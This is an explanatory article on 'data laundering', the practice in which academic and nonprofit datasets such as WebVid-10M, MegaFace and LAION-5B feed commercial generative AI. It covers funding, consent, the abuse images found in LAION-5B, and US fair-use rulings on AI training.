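# "Data laundering": nonprofit datasets and commercial generative AI

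## What did Andy Baio mean by "data laundering"?

"Data laundering" is a critic's term for one way of collecting training data for generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request). A university or nonprofit gathers copyrighted or personal material for research, sometimes with a company's money. Companies then build on the result and bear less responsibility for how the researchers obtained the material. The writer and developer Andy Baio gave the phrase this meaning on 30 September 2022, in a post on the blog Waxy.org titled *AI Data Laundering: How Academic and Nonprofit Researchers Shield Tech Companies from Accountability*.

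A generative model learns from a training dataset, a large collection of text, images or video. An image generator needs image-text pairs, each consisting of a picture, or a link to one, and a description. Developers usually get these by scraping, which means running a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds. Training requires copying, because a computer can only learn from a file loaded into it. Many datasets contain only web addresses and descriptions, not the works themselves. Each user of such a link-list dataset has to download the works, so one list can lead many organisations to make their own copies.

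Copying a copyrighted work requires either permission or a rule that makes permission unnecessary. A licence is permission from the rightholder, often with conditions. Creative Commons licences, which are standard licences people can attach to their own work, mostly require credit to the author, and some forbid commercial use. An exception is a rule in the statute that allows copying without permission. British law has one for non-commercial research. American law relies mainly on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work.

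*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that dataset makers and model trainers are often different parties. Releasing a dataset under an open licence does not license the works inside it. Baio's complaint is about what happens between the makers and the trainers.

### The videos behind Make-A-Video

Baio wrote the post in response to Make-A-Video, a system that generates short videos from written descriptions, which Meta announced on 29 September 2022. Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022) explained in *Make-A-Video* that the system learned what things look like from captioned images and how things move from video without captions. The images were 2.3 billion image-caption pairs from the lists of LAION, a German nonprofit association. The video came from WebVid-10M and from 10 million clips in the larger HD-VILA-100M collection. Earlier teams had collected private video for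 such work, and Singer and colleagues presented it as an advantage that they used "only public datasets", which other researchers could also obtain. Their paragraph on the training data names the datasets but not the websites the material came from.

WebVid-10M came from the University of Oxford. Bain, Nagrani and colleagues (2021), in *Frozen in Time*, were building a system to find videos that match a sentence, and they needed clips with good captions. They gathered 2.5 million, then used the same method to extend the set to 10 million. They described the source only as the web. In a single sentence on the legal basis, they said that the British exceptions for non-commercial research and private study authorised the use of the data. On the project's GitHub page, which survives in iejMac's copy of *WebVid Dataset*, they said they owned no copyright in the material and set terms that users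 had to accept.

WebVid-10M was published as a single 2.7-gigabyte table with a link, a duration and a caption for each video. To make it searchable, the developer Simon Willison loaded the table into a database, added text search and a video player, and put it online. He had built a similar tool with Baio for LAION's images a few weeks earlier. All 10,727,582 links began with the same Shutterstock prefix, Willison (2022) reported in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*. As far as Willison could tell, the videos were the watermarked previews that Shutterstock, a stock-footage seller, offers customers for free. Although Singer and colleagues had excluded LAION images that their filter rated more likely than not to have a watermark, they then trained their video models on this collection full of watermarked videos.

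Xue, Hang and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing High-Resolution Video-Language Representation with Large-Scale Video Transcriptions*, by contrast, built HD-VILA-100M from YouTube. They compiled a list of 14 million videos from popular channels such as BBC Earth and from two earlier video datasets. They kept those with subtitles and a resolution of 720p, limited the hours in each category, and downloaded 3.3 million videos with English transcripts. They then cut these up sentence by sentence into 103 million clips, totaling 371,500 hours.

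Xue and colleagues did this at Microsoft Research Asia, a company laboratory, so about half of Make-A-Video's clips passed from one technology company to another without going through a university or nonprofit. This was mass copying from a platform, but it is a poor example of the pattern Baio's title describes.

WebVid fits Baio's term much better, because academics collected the clips under a rule for non-commercial research and a company then trained on them. Even so, Meta did not fund the collection. Bain and colleagues thank the Royal Society, a British research council and a Google PhD fellowship. There was also no product yet. Meta had promised a public demonstration but given no date, according to The Decoder's *Meta's "Make-a-Video" turns texts into short videos* (2022).

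### The charge and its hedges

Baio described this case as part of a wider practice in which technology companies commonly use datasets and models made by universities and nonprofits, and sometimes fund that work. He named Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, as one such funder. As The Decoder summarised the process, researchers assemble a dataset in an academic setting and release it under an open licence, a company's own researchers train models on it, and commercial use follows later.

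On 2 October, Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) highlighted the central passage, in which Baio wrote that outsourcing data collection and training to non-commercial bodies "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". In the next sentence, Baio called it unclear whether training on copyrighted material infringes at all, and said only that infringement is "a harder case to make" when the collection and training took place in a non-commercial setting.

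So the legal part of Baio's charge was a guess about how hard a lawsuit would be while the law was unsettled. He described what the arrangement makes possible, but did not show that Meta or anyone else had chosen it for that reason. The Decoder noted that Baio and Willison had also assumed Meta had no permission from the people who made the videos.

"Laundering" is too strong a word for this argument. Money laundering presupposes a crime and an intention to hide it, and Baio established neither. The metaphor does describe how the origin of the material gets lost. A reader of the Meta paper would learn that the material came from a public dataset, and a reader who went back to the Oxford paper would learn that it came from "the web". A reader had to open the table of ten million addresses to trace it to Shutterstock.

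### MegaFace

Baio's older example was MegaFace, a dataset of faces for training and testing face recognition. The pictures came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users can put Creative Commons licences on their uploads. By February 2022, more than 302 million items on Flickr carried a licence that bars commercial use, according to figures compiled in *Creative Commons Biometrics* (Harvey, 2022).

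In June 2014 Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, released a list of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos for research. Yahoo's researchers wanted to help colleagues who lacked the data that companies like Facebook and Google had, as the New York Times reported in *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (2019). They did not notify the users, but they distributed links instead of pictures so that a photo would disappear from the collection once its owner deleted it or made it private. They also described the collection as "free and legal to use", which Harvey considers misleading because nearly all the licences set conditions.

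A team at the University of Washington undid the safeguard in 2015. It downloaded the pictures, marked the faces and distributed the image files themselves. Baio put the dataset at 3.5 million photos of more than 670,000 people. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, counted 3,311,471 photos of 672,057 people, and found that the photographers had barred commercial use of 69% of the photos. All of the licences required crediting the photographer, but Harvey found no credits in the dataset. The university replied that each photo carries a number leading back to the photographer's Flickr account. Reporters did trace photographers through those numbers, although the files credited nobody.

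The university asked people who downloaded MegaFace to use it only for "noncommercial research and educational purposes". LAION sets a similar condition on its newer video dataset, 97.1% of which comes from YouTube. But companies were involved in MegaFace from the start. Samsung, Google and a National Science Foundation programme with Intel helped to fund it. Google, Tencent, SenseTime and NtechLab were among more than 100 organisations that entered the university's face-recognition contest in 2015 and 2016. According to Baio, MegaFace was downloaded more than 6,000 times, including by companies and government agencies. The New York Times named the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and TikTok's parent company ByteDance among them, and Harvey's *MegaFace* page also lists requests from Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

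A download does not prove commercial use. SenseTime told the New York Times that its researchers used MegaFace only for academic purposes. NtechLab said that it deleted the files after the contest and never trained the main version of its algorithm on them. Outsiders could not readily check either statement. This supports Baio's argument, because once the files are out, a non-commercial condition depends on the good faith of whoever holds them. The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that the contest was over and the upkeep was too burdensome. By then, other groups had derived new datasets from it, including DiveFace and TinyFace. According to Harvey, several face datasets that their makers withdrew soon reappeared as file-sharing downloads or new copies on GitHub.

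MegaFace gives less support to the idea that academic datasets shield companies. Illinois has a biometric privacy law that forbids private entities from scanning someone's face without consent, and lets the person claim $1,000 per use, or $5,000 if the use was reckless. The University of Washington, which collected the dataset, responded that it is a public university and that the law "targets private entities". That defense protected the university but was not available to companies that used the dataset, such as Google and Amazon. Legal experts in Illinois told the New York Times that the combined liability of the companies that had processed Illinois faces could exceed a billion dollars.

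### Three claims in one phrase

Baio's post joins three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

One claim is that companies pay for datasets that researchers make, and then train on them. Documents can show whether this is true, and the two examples differ. Google helped fund MegaFace and also entered its contest. Meta used WebVid, but there is no sign that it paid for the dataset.

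Another claim is that going through a university or nonprofit protects the company from legal liability. Neither example tests this for copyright. Meta still had to make or obtain its own copies of the Shutterstock clips, and an exception for Oxford's non-commercial research does not obviously cover a company's copying. If a court held Meta liable, the legal claim would be wrong, but the facts about funding and use would not change.

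The remaining claim is that nobody asked the people whose work or faces went into the dataset, and that afterwards they can find no one to hold responsible. This could be true even if every copy were lawful. It could also be true with no nonprofit involved, as HD-VILA-100M suggests.

What happened after WebVid's release complicates Baio's complaint about accountability. In January 2023 Shutterstock announced that Meta planned to train and evaluate its systems on Shutterstock's images, videos and music, and said it was one of the first companies to pay artists for such contributions. Shutterstock also sent WebVid's maintainer a cease-and-desist request. The project stopped supplying even the links from 23 February 2024, according to m-bain's *WebVid Dataset* (2021), though the maintainer hinted in the same notice that copies could be found elsewhere. Shutterstock, a large rightholder, thus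 got the academic to stop and Meta to become a customer. Flickr users with family photos in MegaFace had no such intermediary, and the complaint applies much more strongly to them.

### How others have used the phrase

Other papers use similar terms differently. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) uses "license laundering" to mean reposting a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, typically by someone who does not own it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) tracks datasets that have no known licence but whose descendant models and applications do. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) uses "data laundering" to mean a developer's rewriting of protected text before training on it, so that the owner cannot detect the use.

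Baio's sense of the term reached legal scholarship within a year or two. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright along the generative-AI supply chain, cites his post. *Unsettled Law* (2024) has a short section headed "Data Laundering" that turns the pattern into a hypothetical case. Entity X is not allowed to access certain data, but Entity Y is, perhaps because it does academic research. Y publishes what it collects, and X downloads it. *Unsettled Law* asks, without answering, whether this is a problem and, if not, whether it becomes one when X pays for the collection knowing that Y will probably release the data, or when the two are partners in a joint venture. Baio's own examples differ in how involved the company was. Meta seems only to have downloaded WebVid, while Google had contributed funding to MegaFace before its researchers used it.

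## Who paid for, built and used the nonprofit datasets?

Stable Diffusion fits Baio's charge better than Make-A-Video does, because the company behind it helped fund the research it later used. The model was trained on LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions that LAION began distributing on 31 March 2022. LAION's defence and the complaints against it both depend on who copied what.

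### From web pages to image-text pairs

The raw material came from Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. The archive holds each page's code, which includes the address of any picture on the page and often an "alt text", a short description for screen readers or for when the picture fails to load. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used these addresses and alt texts as their candidate pairs.

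Alt text is often a string of search keywords or a product code, so the team had to check each description against its picture, and for that they needed the picture itself. About 300 small cloud computers downloaded images in parallel, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The team dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image. They scored the rest with CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts a picture or a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). OpenAI had trained CLIP so that a picture and a fitting caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $v$ and the text vector $w$:

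$$s = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the image and text vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Schuhmann and colleagues removed English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26, which cut roughly 50 billion images to just under 6 billion. The published table gives each picture's address, alt text, dimensions and score, along with estimates of how likely it is to be pornographic or watermarked, but doesn't include the picture itself.

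### Who copies what

LAION's *Questions, answered* calls the datasets "simply indexes to the internet" and says that LAION discarded the photos after scoring them. A stock photographer who asked LAION in 2023 to remove his pictures got much the same answer, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). That description is accurate for the file LAION publishes, but several parties make copies of the images between the web page and the trained model.

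| Step | Who copies | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving web pages | Common Crawl | Page code, with image addresses and alt texts, in public snapshots |
| Downloading pictures to score them | LAION and its volunteers | Scores; LAION says it deleted the pictures |
| Downloading the selected pictures again to compute finer vectors | LAION | About 9 terabytes of vectors, which LAION used for a search tool |
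| Downloading pictures for training | Each laboratory or company | The trainer's own image files and the model |

LAION therefore downloaded more than the final list suggests. Volunteers, whom Schuhmann and colleagues thank, did some of this downloading on their home computers. LAION also wrote software that makes it easy to download the images from the list. The team estimates that anyone with ten machines can download them all in a week, so a well-equipped company can use the list of links almost as easily as a folder of images.

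Unlike LAION's datasets, which link to images, Books3 contained the full text of almost 200,000 pirated books. It was part of The Pile, a text collection of about 800 gigabytes that EleutherAI, then an informal group of volunteers, released at the end of 2020. An author could not stop further downloads of Books3 by removing a book from the source it was copied from. A photographer who deletes a picture from a website breaks LAION's link to it, although copies that others have already made survive.

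### The money behind Stable Diffusion

LAION started before Stability AI funded it. According to a 2023 Bloomberg profile republished by Gulf News, co-founder Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher, and other members of an online chat group began the project in 2021, after OpenAI presented its image generator DALL-E. Schuhmann feared that a few companies would end up controlling the technology. The group collected 3 million image-text pairs within weeks and released a set of 400 million after three months. Nobody received a salary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made a donation in 2021.

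Then Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, joined the chat and offered to pay for computing. He attached no conditions, but he was planning an AI business and wanted to train its product on LAION's data. The volunteers thought he was a crank. About four weeks later, they had access to cloud processors that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque's company, Stability AI, later hired two of LAION's researchers. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that he had turned down job offers and had made no money from LAION.

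Stability AI did not found LAION, but it helped pay for LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues disclosed that Stability AI and Hugging Face sponsored the work and thanked both for "continuous financial support", but did not state the amounts. A German public supercomputing centre also gave computing time. It is unclear from either account whether Mostaque's offer came before September 2021, when the filtering for LAION-5B began.

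A larger contribution went into the model. Stable Diffusion builds on latent diffusion, a method that Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and three colleagues published in December 2021. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step, and doing this on a compressed version of the picture takes much less computation. Baio credited the work to Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, while Mostaque credited Heidelberg in a tweet. The latent diffusion paper lists both universities. Björn Ommer's research group moved from Heidelberg to Munich in 2021, before Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022.

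Patrick Esser, one of the paper's five authors, worked for Runway, which sells AI video tools. The model's documentation lists Rombach and Esser as its developers, so Stable Diffusion was not a purely academic product. In its repository, the university group thanks Stability for a "generous compute donation" and LAION for its support. According to the documentation, training took 150,000 processor-hours, which Mostaque valued at about $600,000 at market prices. That is about sixty times the value of the cloud access that Schuhmann remembered.

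The training used the English part of LAION-5B and two subsets that LAION had selected from the full dataset, one of 170 million high-resolution images and one of 120 million images that software had rated as attractive. Accounts differ on who did the training. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes the earliest versions to Stability's researchers, whereas the repository describes them as the university group's work on donated computers. The partners also disagreed over who controlled the model. When Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022, Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request.

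The model's licence allows commercial use, subject to a list of forbidden purposes, and Stability sold access to it through a service called DreamStudio. By 2023 the company was seeking a valuation of $4 billion.

This confirms the first of Baio's claims in the case of Stable Diffusion. A company funded a nonprofit and a university group, then built a business on what they made. It also comes close to the hypothetical in *Unsettled Law*, in which a company pays for a collection knowing that the collector will probably release it. The claim that Stability chose this route to avoid liability remains an allegation. No document or statement from the company shows that motive. Mostaque openly acknowledged supporting both groups, so concealment was probably not the aim, although a company can benefit from an arrangement without hiding it.

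### What open release did for the funder and for everyone else

LAION presents itself as a remedy for corporate secrecy. OpenAI had published CLIP but kept its 400 million training pairs private. Google had trained a model called BASIC on 6.6 billion pairs that nobody outside the company could examine. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that this secrecy concentrated research in a few industrial laboratories, and that an open dataset would let others take part.

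Those private datasets weaken Baio's account in one respect. Google's was bigger than LAION-5B, so a rich company did not need a nonprofit to collect images for it. But a free dataset is very valuable to a new and much smaller company like Stability. LAION released its data to everyone, which benefited its funder, Stability, as well as Stability's competitors. Google acknowledged using LAION data for its image generators Imagen and Parti. Schuhmann suspects that other large companies use the data without disclosing it, but he has offered no evidence.

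LAION advised against commercial use of LAION-5B. In the document accompanying the dataset, Schuhmann and colleagues approved it for "purely academic endeavors" and wrote that nobody should put a model trained on the unedited data into production. They were worried about bias and harmful content, not copyright. Yet they cited Stable Diffusion as one example of the dataset's usefulness, and released the list under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. MegaFace, by contrast, came with a non-commercial condition.

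The best argument for LAION is that outsiders could inspect its data. Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that without LAION-5B, companies could have built private datasets that raised the same questions but were closed to scrutiny. The photographer who complained to LAION would then have had no way to learn that his pictures were in use, although finding one's pictures in a dataset is only useful to someone who can do something about it. Salvaggio (2024), a severe critic, accepts part of the argument in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*, noting that independent researchers uncovered the dataset's worst contents, not Stability, OpenAI or Midjourney.

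### How many of the images came with permission?

Schuhmann and colleagues argued that website owners had consented because the crawl followed robots.txt, a file listing what a site wants crawlers to avoid. They conceded that people in the photographs might never have agreed to the upload, and that nobody notified them. The University of Washington's office for research on human subjects had told the team that the project needed no ethics review because the data were public and the researchers did not interact with anyone.

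The robots.txt argument is weak. LAION relies on Common Crawl to comply with robots.txt, but Common Crawl fetched the pages, and LAION then fetched the pictures itself. Also, a site owner who allowed crawlers so that search engines could find the site was not deciding whether its pictures could be used to train image generators.

Three economists at the University of Lausanne compared the full dataset with the subset of images that had a clear licence or an identifiable rightsholder, to see how the mix of subjects would change if developers had to respect copyright. *Licensing, Copyright and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Dalaud and Shcherbakov, 2024) outlined this method for 2 billion images. The full study, *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025), found that fewer than 0.01% of the images were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. At that rate, the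 whole of LAION-5B would contain fewer than 600,000 such images.

Looser definitions give somewhat higher figures. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, cite the same study as finding that fewer than 1 in 1,000 entries contain any licence information. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a report for the European Parliament, puts the share of rightsholders who had actively opted in at about 7 in 10,000 and the share who had opted out at about 2 in 100, so the great majority had done neither.

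The default therefore decides almost everything. If developers need permission, nearly the whole dataset disappears, and what is left is a skewed sample of the web. If they may use whatever nobody has reserved, they keep about 98%. Shcherbakov and colleagues conclude that an opt-out system is more practical and distorts the data less. Peukert turns this into a formula. If a share $\sigma$ of the works is available, their representativeness is

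$$\theta(\sigma) = \sigma^{2.88}$$

with the exponent estimated from the LAION study. Removing 2% of the works lowers the value from 1 to about 0.94. Keeping only 7 in 10,000 lowers it to less than a billionth, a figure nobody should take literally, but it does convey how little a permission-only dataset would resemble the web.

This argument concerns the quality of datasets and does not show that people who did not opt out consented. Peukert reports that the opt-outs came mostly from a few large rightsholders such as stock-photo sites, which have the staff and motive to object. When the photo-sharing platform Unsplash released its users' images for commercial AI use, uploads fell by roughly 20%, which suggests that many photographers minded. In Peukert's model, an exception with an opt-out is the worst policy for society, because it shrinks the available data and pays nobody to create more.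 He prefers a compulsory licence, under which developers may use everything and pay a fixed royalty.

The number of objections found also depends on where one looks. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* examined DataComp, a similar collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and found at least 122 million with some sign of a copyright notice, or about 1%. But among samples from the 50 most common websites, 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping. An opt-out rate of 2% may therefore leave out many refusals written in a form that no filter checked.

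A missing licence also does not mean that copying was unlawful. Some unlicensed pictures are in the public domain, and an exception may cover the copying of others. *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (Schultz) describes a search for the word "copyright" in a set of 40 million LAION images, which turned up many false claims. McGill University appeared as the owner of an 1806 drawing of Napoleon, and Ticketmaster as the owner of a rock album cover that belongs to a photographer. The Lausanne figures are relevant to the consent claim because they measure how rarely anyone had given permission.

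Copyright does not help some of the people affected, because a patient may not own the copyright in a photograph of themselves. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets* describes private medical photographs that ended up in the data although they should never have been online. Under European data protection law, LAION will delete an entry if an identifiable person shown in it asks, but it cannot recall older versions that circulate through file-sharing networks. For anything else, it refers people to the website hosting the picture.

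### Who answered for the abuse images

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and its earlier list, LAION-400M, "out of an abundance of caution", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material in their public chat as early as 2021. They had run an automated filter, but Salvaggio, citing the Stanford report, says they consulted no child safety experts and never checked the links against lists of known abuse images.

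LAION removed 2,236 links and republished the list in 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the release came with a recommendation that makers of web-scale datasets work with expert organisations. The nonprofit had taken responsibility for the data and changed its practice, but a new list could not alter copies that others had already downloaded, or models already trained on them. David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, warned that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid doing so. Responsibility for those copies lay with their holders, and no public register shows who they are. The withdrawal also affected artists, because several websites that let them search LAION for their work shut their search tools within two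 weeks.

### Common Crawl

Gil Elbaz, a technology entrepreneur, founded Common Crawl, the archive underlying LAION-5B, and his family's foundation provided nearly all of its funding for fifteen years. OpenAI drew most of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl in 2020, and Google and Meta also trained language models on it. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic each donated $250,000, as the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025. These donations came after AI companies were already relying on the archive, so they cannot explain why it exists, though they may help to keep it going.

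Common Crawl distributes the text of web pages, which makes it more like Books3 than like LAION's list of links. If a newspaper deletes an article or puts it behind a paywall, the article stays in earlier snapshots. Some paywalls also don't stop the crawler, because the site sends the whole article and a program in the reader's browser then hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's software saves the page without running that program.

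Reisner reported that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles while the articles remained in its archives. Its director, Rich Skrenta, told him the file format does not allow deletion, and that publishers who did not want their work copied should not have put it on the open web. Common Crawl then published a rebuttal denying that it had misled publishers and saying that its crawler does not log in to websites or evade access restrictions. In the Bloomberg profile of LAION that Gulf News republished, Elbaz had compared AI training to an artist visiting museums for inspiration, and said society should decide which uses are legal.

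## Does a nonprofit's role protect a company under US copyright law?

Moreno (2024), in *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question*, reported that AI companies have argued that it does, both in lawsuits and in comments to the US Copyright Office. They said the material is fair use because nonprofits such as Common Crawl and LAION collect it for academic research and give it away. Baio had warned that a court could excuse the researchers and a company could then profit from their copying. But American courts generally judge each use separately. A company that downloads the images listed in a dataset and trains on them makes its own copies, so it needs its own defence.

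### How much a non-commercial purpose counts

The first of the four fair use factors is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. The others are the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. *Unsettled Law* describes the nature of the work and the amount copied as usually the least important factors, and even less relevant to generative AI. Most cases therefore depend on the purpose of the use and its market effect.

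A non-commercial purpose counts in the user's favour, but courts also ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, scanned printed books and lent the scans free of charge, never lending more copies at once than it held in print. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that the lending was non-commercial but found that it was not transformative and not fair use. Readers used the scans just as they would use the publishers' own e-books, so the free copies could replace paid ones.

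LAION would have a better argument than the Internet Archive, because it copied pictures to analyse them and published links instead of the pictures. The same appeals court accepted a comparable use in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), where a group of university libraries copied whole books to make them searchable.

That case also shows that a nonprofit's status does not settle whether a company may use the same copies. Google had scanned the libraries' books and given the libraries digital versions, and authors sued both. The court ruled for the libraries in 2014. It examined Google's service separately and ruled for Google in 2015 because the service helped people find books and showed them only short extracts.

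In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a commercial copy shop sold photocopied course readings to students. The Sixth Circuit held that the shop could not rely on the students' educational purpose to excuse its own sales. It did not need to decide whether the students could have made the copies themselves. The Supreme Court held more generally in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that the same copying can be fair for one purpose but not another.

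None of these cases involved a research dataset that a company later used to train a commercial model. Meaghan Kent, a copyright lawyer whom Moreno interviewed, thought courts could rule differently on whether commercial use means that the company, the dataset's maker, or both lose their defence. Another lawyer, Evan Gourvitz, thought how a company uses the material matters more than whether it paid the organisation supplying it. Common Crawl's terms make the people who download its archive responsible for not violating intellectual property rights. But anyone can download the files without clicking to agree, and Moreno found it unclear how the organisation enforces the terms.

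### Commercial training can be fair without a nonprofit

Two federal judges in California ruled on commercial AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of language models on books was fair use. He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought. But he did not excuse Anthropic's storage of pirated books in a central library, which he judged separately from the training, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes.

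Anthropic's pirated library included Books3, which was also part of The Pile. Books3's circulation among researchers did not make Anthropic's stored copies lawful. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion and that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company on training, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can produce enormous numbers of competing works. Unlike Alsup, he considered the downloading of the books together with the training, because Meta had downloaded them to train its models. The use of pirate libraries could still count against Meta, for instance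 if its downloads had helped those libraries keep going.

Under Alsup's approach, a company must justify acquiring and keeping its copies even if the training is fair use, whereas Chhabria gave the eventual purpose more weight. *Unsettled Law* had raised the underlying problem a year earlier. A rule that ignores the data's origin whenever someone else made the dataset would give companies a reason to rely on others to take the material. Neither judge adopted such a rule.

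These rulings count against Baio's legal argument. A company can win without a nonprofit, so it may not need the protection he described. And when a company's copies are unlawful, getting them from a collection that someone else assembled does not make them lawful.

The first appellate ruling went against the company. ROSS Intelligence, a now-closed startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with relevant and irrelevant passages. LegalEase and its subcontractor based thousands of the questions on headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit upheld a finding that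 ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The court held that the use was not fair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

Using an intermediary did not help ROSS, but the ruling leaves the hardest part of Baio's scenario undecided. ROSS did not dispute on appeal that LegalEase's copying counted as its own, so the judges had no reason to say when copying by a contractor, or by a nonprofit that a company funds, counts as the company's own. Montgomery-Reeves also stressed that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages rather than generating new text. The decision also does not bind the federal courts in California and New York, where most of the large suits against generative AI companies are pending.

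Lawyers expect plaintiffs to test its reasoning there anyway, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, gave its reading of the case in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use. Stephanos Bibas, who sat as the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, had also found the case difficult, revising parts of his 2023 opinion before ruling for Thomson Reuters in 2025.

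In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office considered non-commercial research likely to be fair use if the system's output does not reproduce the works. It considered copying from pirate sites unlikely to be fair use when the result competes with the originals and licences are reasonably available. Most commercial training falls between these cases. A company that trains a paid image generator on a research dataset cannot simply claim the same position as the researchers who made the dataset, because the company's purpose and effect on the market are different. Courts do not have to follow the report.

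### Entity X, Entity Y and who is liable

The hypothetical in *Unsettled Law*, where Entity Y may copy data that Entity X may not, is easier to analyse if each copy and each ground for liability is considered separately. Anyone who makes or distributes an unlawful copy infringes directly, even if they don't know it is unlawful. Contributory liability covers someone who deliberately brings about another person's infringement. Vicarious liability covers someone who profits directly from another person's infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Contributory and vicarious liability both require that someone else has infringed.

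Suppose first that Y copies the data for research and releases it, and X downloads it without any contact with Y. If Y's research copying is fair use, it does not infringe, but Y needs a separate justification for distributing the copies to the public. X makes its own copies when it downloads the files and again when it trains. It may therefore be directly liable for that copying, and Y's research purpose is not a defense for X. If Y releases only links, as LAION did, it does not distribute the works, which helps Y much more than X.

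Some American rules for researchers would not let Y release the material. Since 2021, for example, an exemption has let researchers at nonprofit universities break the digital locks on e-books and films for text and data mining. The universities must keep the resulting copies secure, so Y could not rely on the exemption to publish a collection for X. The exemption also applies only to the ban on breaking locks, so the researchers still need a copyright defence for the copying itself.

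Now suppose X paid for Y's collection, knowing that Y would probably release it. X could still face a direct claim for its own downloading and training. The payment adds a possible contributory claim over Y's copying, but only if that copying infringed. Baio's argument has some force here, because if a court finds that Y's copying was fair use, there is no basis for holding X liable for it.

The Supreme Court made claims against funders harder in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The court held that knowledge was not enough and that the plaintiffs had to show Cox intended the infringement, either by proving that it encouraged customers to infringe or that it tailored its service to infringement. Cox sold a general service to the public, so applying the ruling to a research grant requires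 some caution. But it suggests that a rightsholder could not win merely by proving that a company gave a laboratory money or computing time and knew about the copying. A contract requiring the laboratory to gather unlicensed works for the company's product would be much stronger evidence of intent.

Funding could also weaken Y's fair use defence. If Y collects material to a sponsor's specification and the sponsor benefits commercially, a court may see the collection as part of the sponsor's business. A court would have less reason to do so if the sponsor made an unrestricted donation to an open project.

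If X and Y are partners, a court could attribute Y's copying to X directly, for instance because Y acted as X's agent. X could also be vicariously liable if it had the right to supervise the collection and profited directly from the infringement. *Cox* narrowed contributory liability but did not change the test for vicarious liability. A close partnership is therefore riskier for X than downloading from a stranger, although X would have to defend its own copies in either case.

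### When the company receives only a model

The objection that every user makes its own copies is weaker if Y collects the images, trains an image generator and gives X only the finished model, because X may never have downloaded a training image. An artist who objects to the training would then have to sue Y or show that X was responsible for what Y did.

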